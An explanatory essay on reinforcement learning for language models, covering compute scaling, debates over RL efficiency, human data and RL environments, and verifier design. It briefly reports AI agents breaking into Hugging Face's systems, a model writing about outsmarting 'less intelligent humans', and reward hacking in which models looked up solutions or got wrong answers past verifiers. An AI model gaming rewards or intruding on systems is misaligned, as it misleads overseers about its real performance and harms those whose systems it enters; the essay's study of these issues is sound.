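Before o1, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could then scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and that xAI's grew by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

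Growth this fast was possible because RL started so small. The table shows what each tenfold increase does to the total if pretraining stays the same:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total, with pretraining as 1 | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5× |

The first hundredfold increase only doubles the total. The next tenfold increase costs more than a year of growth at the frontier's fivefold rate.

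If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. That roughly fits what xAI has disclosed. In July 2025, ten months after o1, it presented Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL had taken about as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek has been more cautious, reporting that post-training for V3.2, its December 2025 model, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining.

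It isn't clear whether xAI's chart compares operations or chip time. One commentator estimates that equal chip time would mean about four times as many operations in pretraining as in RL. In that case, RL increased Grok 4's total FLOP by a quarter rather than doubling it. Even a doubling would account for less than a tenth, on a logarithmic scale, of the 1,600-fold growth in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

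### GPT-5 and the forecast for GPT-6

While RL still used little compute, it gave developers a reason to use less compute in total. Each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, spending \$200 million on pretraining and \$2 million on older post-training methods gives the same result as spending \$20 million on pretraining and \$2 million on the new ones. Epoch calls the factor of ten rough because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

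The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself mostly because it lacked time. RL on a very large model is slow, and so are the experiments needed to get it right. RL also needs a large supply of good problems, which people must design and collect. Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing ground in coding. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. A smaller GPT-5 was quicker to improve and cheaper to run.

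Other companies made the same choice. Epoch estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by 56. The largest training runs did grow roughly fivefold a year, but they no longer reliably produced the best models. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025.

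Epoch forecast in September 2025 that the dip would be temporary. It reasoned that developers could expand post-training only by raising total compute once it took up a large part of the budget, and that OpenAI would soon have many more chips. GPT-6 would therefore probably use more training compute than both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said Astra came from its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. This supports the forecast, but OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, and the number of chips isn't enough to calculate one. If they were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, and ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would have done about $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is three times the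 estimate for GPT-4.5 from the middle of Epoch's ranges. If most of the run was RL at 10% utilisation, the total would be only $2 \times 10^{26}$, slightly less than GPT-4.5's. Astra's run probably did use more FLOP than GPT-4.5's, but "largest" could also mean the most chips or the most chip time.

OpenAI planned an even larger RL run for later versions of Astra. In July 2026, agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new security requirements but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. In late September, the Associated Press reported that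 OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. This pause presumably includes the large run, though OpenAI didn't name it.

These pauses show how important RL has become to OpenAI, since a single RL run can be among its largest planned uses of compute. They also show that safety problems can slow the growth of training compute, as can limits on chips and money.

### Curves that level off

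Pretraining became a predictable investment once researchers had scaling laws for it. Khatri and colleagues tried to find similar laws for RL. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training recipes, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of problems it solved, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve in RL compute $C$:

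$$R = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score climbs. For ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study, $B$ was about 2. At that value, the model makes 20% of the gain by half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% by four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. After that, more RL on the same model with the same problems achieves very little.

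In the longest run, which took 100,000 chip-hours, the researchers fitted the curve to the first half and correctly forecast the second. The forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their pretraining law over many factors of ten.

The ceiling depends on the recipe. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate answers and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first. A recipe that leads early can end up behind, so developers can't choose one just by comparing scores from short runs.

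Using a larger model helped most. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, it passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. If this holds at larger scales, pretraining and RL are complements. A developer who has reached the ceiling with one model can train a bigger one, add harder problems or allow longer answers, all of which take more compute.

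These results cover mathematics and some coding. RL's effects are less predictable outside the subject of its training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. How well early results predicted later ones also varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. Pretraining improves a model at almost everything people write about, but for RL a developer may need separate problems and verifiers for each skill.

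### Does RL scale badly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, which showed that 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute used for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, but the one for RL is half as steep. Going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

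R1-Zero also fits. Its 10,400 training steps used roughly 10,000 times the compute of the first step, and its score rose by 62 points. But such factors can sound worse than they are, because multiplying a tiny amount of compute by 10,000 may cost only \$200,000.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. He treated 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT model to the next, as worth about 1,000 times more compute when answering. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as compute when answering for the same gain, so matching that step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold and had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by a million, which nobody can afford. He expected that one more tenfold increase might still bring a jump in reasoning, but that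 scaling RL would no longer be cheap after that.

The millionfold figure is sensitive to its inputs. Ord cites Jones's board-game experiments for one of them, but in those experiments ten times more training replaced only about fifteen times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace 225 times more search instead of 1,000, and the required increase in RL would fall from a millionfold to about 50,000-fold. That increase would still be far out of reach for a developer whose RL already uses as much compute as pretraining.

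### One bit per attempt

Ord's explanation for the poor scaling is that RL provides very little information. A reward that is either pass or fail carries at most one bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per rollout. This equals one bit when $p$ is 50% but only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%, because a failure was then almost certain anyway. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token.

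In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. RL also takes about $8N$ operations per token instead of $6N$, so pretraining supplies about 38,000 times as much information per operation. This is consistent with Ord's estimate of more than 10,000. The gap is wider for agents, because they may work for hours and produce far more text before anyone can tell whether they succeeded.

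Counting bits overstates the gap, though. Most of the information in a web page concerns choices that no model could predict, such as which of two synonyms the writer preferred. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, only about 8% of the loss was avoidable, which reduces the ratio to about 3,000. Rewards also provide information about which of the model's own methods work, rather than about how someone else writes. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during training, although all the right-or-wrong verdicts it received would fit in 700 kilobytes.

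Developers can also get more information from each rollout by giving partial credit for the tests that a program passes, or by scoring the steps of a solution separately. Khatri and colleagues list such rewards as a subject for future work. But detailed scores usually come from another model, which can cause problems, as DeepSeek's experience with reward models suggests.

### What the results of 2026 suggest

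Epoch AI and Ord disagree sharply about how useful RL is. In explaining GPT-5, Epoch wrote that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's figures, matching a threefold increase in pretraining compute would take about 27 times more RL compute. Much of the difference comes from what they count as RL's effect. Epoch compares finished models, which think for longer than their predecessors. Ord attributes most of the improvement to the longer thinking, which the developer must pay for with every answer. But the longer thinking is itself a product of RL, since a base model gains little from extra tokens.

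One critic of Ord's argument said that total compute was still growing quickly and that the returns to pretraining hadn't become much worse. The critic saw RL as an addition to pretraining and expected progress to continue even if RL soon reached its limits.

Measured progress has not slowed since then. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning training, it has risen by only 6 points a year. As of November 2026, Epoch describes the rise as linear, although by late 2025 RL had supposedly reached the point where further gains require much more compute. This counts against a forecast of slower progress overall, but not necessarily against Ord's claim about RL, because the index doesn't hold answer length fixed and he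 expected much of the further progress to come from longer thinking.

A better test would compare models that use the same number of tokens. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT‑5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting security flaws and uses far fewer tokens. In one test on recent flaws in a browser component, Astra succeeded far more often than Sol with far fewer tokens. Longer thinking can't explain that result, but more RL, a larger base model or better training methods might. OpenAI hasn't published how it divided Astra's compute among them.

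Ord argues, and Epoch has made much the same point, that once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months, because total training compute can't grow that fast. If a developer keeps the two in proportion, RL compute grows only as quickly as the total. At five times a year, the next tenfold increase takes 17 months instead of four.

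## What human input is still needed

Reinforcement learning lets a language model produce its own training examples, but whether AI systems therefore rely less on human data depends on how reliance is measured. The total amount of human data that developers use has risen enormously since 2012. The amount per unit of compute can fall for reasons unrelated to how much systems need human data. The most important question is whether a system could reach the same ability without human data, and researchers have a clear answer only for games such as Go.

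### Text per operation

For a language model, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ fixes how much text each operation uses:

$$\frac{D}{C} \approx \frac{1}{6N}$$

The amount of text a model uses per training operation depends only on its number of parameters, $N$. A model with twice as many parameters uses half as much text per operation, even if its developer trains it on more text in total. GPT-3 learned from 0.95 tokens per trillion FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B learned from 0.41, although Meta trained it on 50 times as much text.

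A developer who follows the 20-token rule and raises compute fivefold a year needs 2.2 times as much text each year. Text per operation falls by the same factor, so the fall isn't evidence that computation has replaced text.

The ratio of training tokens to compute can also rise. Qwen3-8B used about 21 tokens per trillion FLOP, 22 times as many as GPT-3, because it is a small model that Alibaba trained for a very long time.

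### Six systems compared

The table compares six systems from earlier sections. The compute figure for the first AlphaGo is a rough estimate based on about four weeks of training on 50 GPUs. K2-Horizon represents recent open models because its developers published how much of its text came from other models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's row includes its base model.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Human examples | Machine-generated examples | Human examples per trillion FLOP |
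|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 1.2 million labelled photographs | none | 2.6 |
| First AlphaGo (2015) | about $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 30 million positions | 30 million positions | about 0.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | none | about 4 billion positions | 0 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 300 billion tokens | none | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 14.8 trillion tokens and 88,000 problems | about 50 billion tokens | 4.5 |
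| K2-Horizon, 32 billion parameters (2026) | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | up to 12 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 2.5 |

Only the Go systems stopped using human data. From AlexNet to R1-Zero, training compute grew about 7 million-fold and the number of human examples grew about 12 million-fold. R1-Zero, often cited as a model that taught itself to reason, used more human text per operation than GPT-3. The text R1-Zero generated during reinforcement learning was less than half a percent of the text its base model was trained on.

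Six chosen cases prove very little, though. AlphaGo Zero is the only system in the table that learned without human examples, and dropping it or adding a few more game-playing programs would change how common such systems appear. The units also aren't comparable, since a labelled photograph contains far more information than a token. The table omits the newest closed models because their developers don't publish these figures.

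The number of examples also doesn't show how much work went into them. People labelled AlexNet's photographs so that computers could learn from them, but they had written most of GPT-3's training text for each other. RL has increased demand for work that people do specifically for training.

### What people supply for reinforcement learning

The largest human contribution to RL is still the text behind the base model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, compared with about $10^{360}$ ways to play a game of Go. It is also easier to learn from random attempts in Go. When two programs play at random, one of them still wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn something from its first games. A language model that picked tokens at random would score zero on practically every attempt and have almost nothing to learn from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025),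 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give this as a reason why RL on language models has to start from a pretrained model.

People also supply the problems and ways to check the answers. DeepSeek's 88,000 reasoning questions came with answers or test cases. Mathematics and programming have many such questions because teachers and contest organisers had already written them.

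Office work has no comparable stock, so developers pay for simulated workplaces, known as RL environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. One environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as summarising revenue by region. Another might imitate a holiday-home booking site, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Each task needs an instruction and a grader, which may be a program or another language model that marks the attempt against a list of criteria. A single copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks.

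Experts write many of these tasks and check each other's work. If a model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, so a second expert may try it without seeing the solution. A founder of a company that builds environments said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at an AI company worried that contractors might just have a language model do the work.

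Developers also need a continuing supply of harder tasks, because existing ones become too easy as models improve. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing if every attempt fails. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

### What tasks and environments cost

Most of the tasks that interviewees had seen cost between \$200 and \$2,000 each, though complex software tasks occasionally cost \$20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around \$20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about \$300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. At \$200 to \$2,000 each, 88,000 new tasks would cost \$18 million to \$176 million, whereas DeepSeek spent only about \$200,000 on the compute for R1-Zero's RL.

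Total spending on environments is much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on them over the following year. That would be about a seventh of what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. The investor Wing VC gives a far lower estimate in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, putting Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is a plan and the second covers only some kinds of environment, but neither is audited.

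Paying people for training data isn't new. Scale AI, which hired people to label and write data for AI companies, had revenue of more than \$1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its former competitors now also sell environments.

Compute still costs developers far more in total. Barber and Denain compare the \$1 billion with the roughly \$19 billion that they expected OpenAI to spend on research compute in 2026. For a single task, however, the two costs can be similar. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at \$15 per million tokens, and five training runs that use the task:

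$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 \times 5 = \$2{,}400$$

Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in a high figure. It takes the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper gives 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the cost to \$600. The length of 500,000 tokens is a projection, and a developer with its own chips may pay less than \$15 per million. The argument for buying good tasks holds even at \$600, because a developer who saves \$200 on a task that turns out to be faulty wastes \$600 in compute.

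### Does RL add abilities?

How much RL could reduce the need for human text depends on whether it teaches a model anything new. It might only make the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, in which case human text would limit what RL can achieve.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

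$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems it can solve at all.

They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had undergone RL. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The pattern was similar in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

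| RL steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the number of problems the model could solve at all fell by about 43. This can happen because RL makes successful approaches more likely and others less likely, including rare ones that would have solved different problems.

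On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. The researchers read its reasoning for 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have produced them itself.

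Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, expanded the range of problems the model could solve. But it doesn't explain where the stronger model's reasoning came from.

Most RL on language models has no search like AlphaGo Zero's, so it can only reward answers the model happens to write, and those stay close to what it learned in pretraining.

### Longer training and harder problems

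Researchers at Nvidia replied with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts they tested.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that ProRL could solve some problems that its starting model could not, but had lost the ability to solve others. One of the puzzles was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. With 15 points, the starting model succeeded on 10% of single attempts and ProRL on all of them, but the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 512 attempts. With 20 points, ProRL succeeded on 88% of single attempts and the starting model on none.

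*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right about different stages of training. Early on, RL favours what already works and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve. With longer training, the model explores more and the range can grow. Using more attempts per problem during training may also help. In a simulation, *BroRL* (2025) found that enough attempts kept correct answers from becoming less likely. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 attempts to 32, pass@128 rose, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one.

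None of these experiments controlled what the base model had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did so in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On problems of that length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the researchers used RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations produced less consistent gains because those problems were too hard.

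Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could apply its skills to stories with a new setting. RL did not produce this transfer when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it worked even on the longest problems. This suggests that the model needs some pretraining text with that setting, though a small amount can be enough.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found the same sharp threshold in a simpler test. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, two of the models still solved none. When Qu first showed one of these two models 100 worked examples of combined problems, RL raised its pass@1 from 6% to 45%.

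The third model went from zero to 48% without any worked combinations. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to build on. They may also help explain why other experiments had conflicting results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to combine steps only if the model had already seen some combinations, whereas earlier work by Yuan and others found that RL alone could teach a model to combine steps.

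RL seems least able to produce a completely different approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), it raised accuracy on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks, and the largest RL runs may behave differently. Still, it suggests that RL can take a model beyond what its base model could practically do, if the base model sometimes succeeds. The examples that make those first successes possible have mostly come from people or from models trained on human text, and they may have to be expensive. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

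### Problems that the model writes itself

If tasks are expensive and become less useful over time, a developer could have the model write them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did this with programming puzzles, using the same model to invent and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the others. It might predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer checks the answer by running the code.

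To encourage puzzles of useful difficulty, Zhao and colleagues had the model attempt each one several times. If $\bar r$ is the share of successful attempts, the reward for inventing the puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one that it always or never solves gets zero. This automates choosing the difficulty of puzzles, which developers otherwise pay people to do. The researchers provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

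Scores improved on standard tests of coding and mathematics, even though none of the puzzles were mathematics problems. The table compares the results with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained by RL on 57,000 curated problems:

| Model | Curated problems in RL | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before RL | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
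| with Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before RL | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points, but their model started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had trained further on code. When both methods start from the same model, the one that uses curated problems scores 1.8 points higher. The additional code, much of which people wrote, raised the score more than the curated problems did.

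The method's "zero data" therefore refers only to the RL stage. The gains also depended on the base model. A coding model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from RL on human problems. Training the model to invent better puzzles added just 1.4 points to the average.

The method requires answers that a computer can check, and Zhao and colleagues allowed only programs that give the same output every time. People are also still needed for supervision. During training, the Llama version wrote that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans", and the researchers concluded that such systems still require oversight.

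### The "era of experience" and its verifiers

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued that learning from experience will eventually matter far more than human data. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can still improve their strongest models, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries that people haven't made. Future systems would act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

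"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that AI systems will come to learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. It offers AlphaProof as an early example, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. However, AlphaProof had an exact proof checker, and the best objection to the forecast is that many tasks have no verifier that is both reliable and easy to run.

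Human graders are too expensive for most RL. If an expert charging \$50 an hour had spent ten minutes on each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the grading would have cost about \$44 million, more than 200 times as much as the compute. Waiting for real results can be just as impractical. It may take months to find out whether a fitness assistant's advice worked, and the person's sleep may have improved for some other reason.

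A cheap verifier that makes a few mistakes can also ruin training on hard tasks. Suppose a model really succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts, and the verifier accepts all of these but also a share $f$ of the failures. The share of rewarded attempts that deserve their reward is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If the verifier accepts 2% of failed attempts ($f = 2\%$), 98% of the rewards go to correct solutions on a task that the model solves half the time, but only 51% do on a task that it solves 2% of the time. RL then makes the rewarded failures more common, especially if the model can repeat whatever got them accepted. More computation doesn't solve this, because with more attempts the model also finds more ways to get wrong answers past the verifier.

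Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named "reward hacking" as a leading concern. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution or found it in later versions of the same program. Even a solution reached without cheating can pass every test and still be badly designed, because unit tests can't easily measure design quality. One founder said a grader takes "many many iterations" to get right.

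Checking the steps as well as the final answer can help. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct reasoning in their arithmetic stories, the models exploited the scoring less and reasoned more accurately. But the researchers had generated every story from a diagram of its correct steps, so a program could check the model's reasoning against it. For a legal brief or a business plan, someone would first have to decide what the correct steps are, and experts may disagree.
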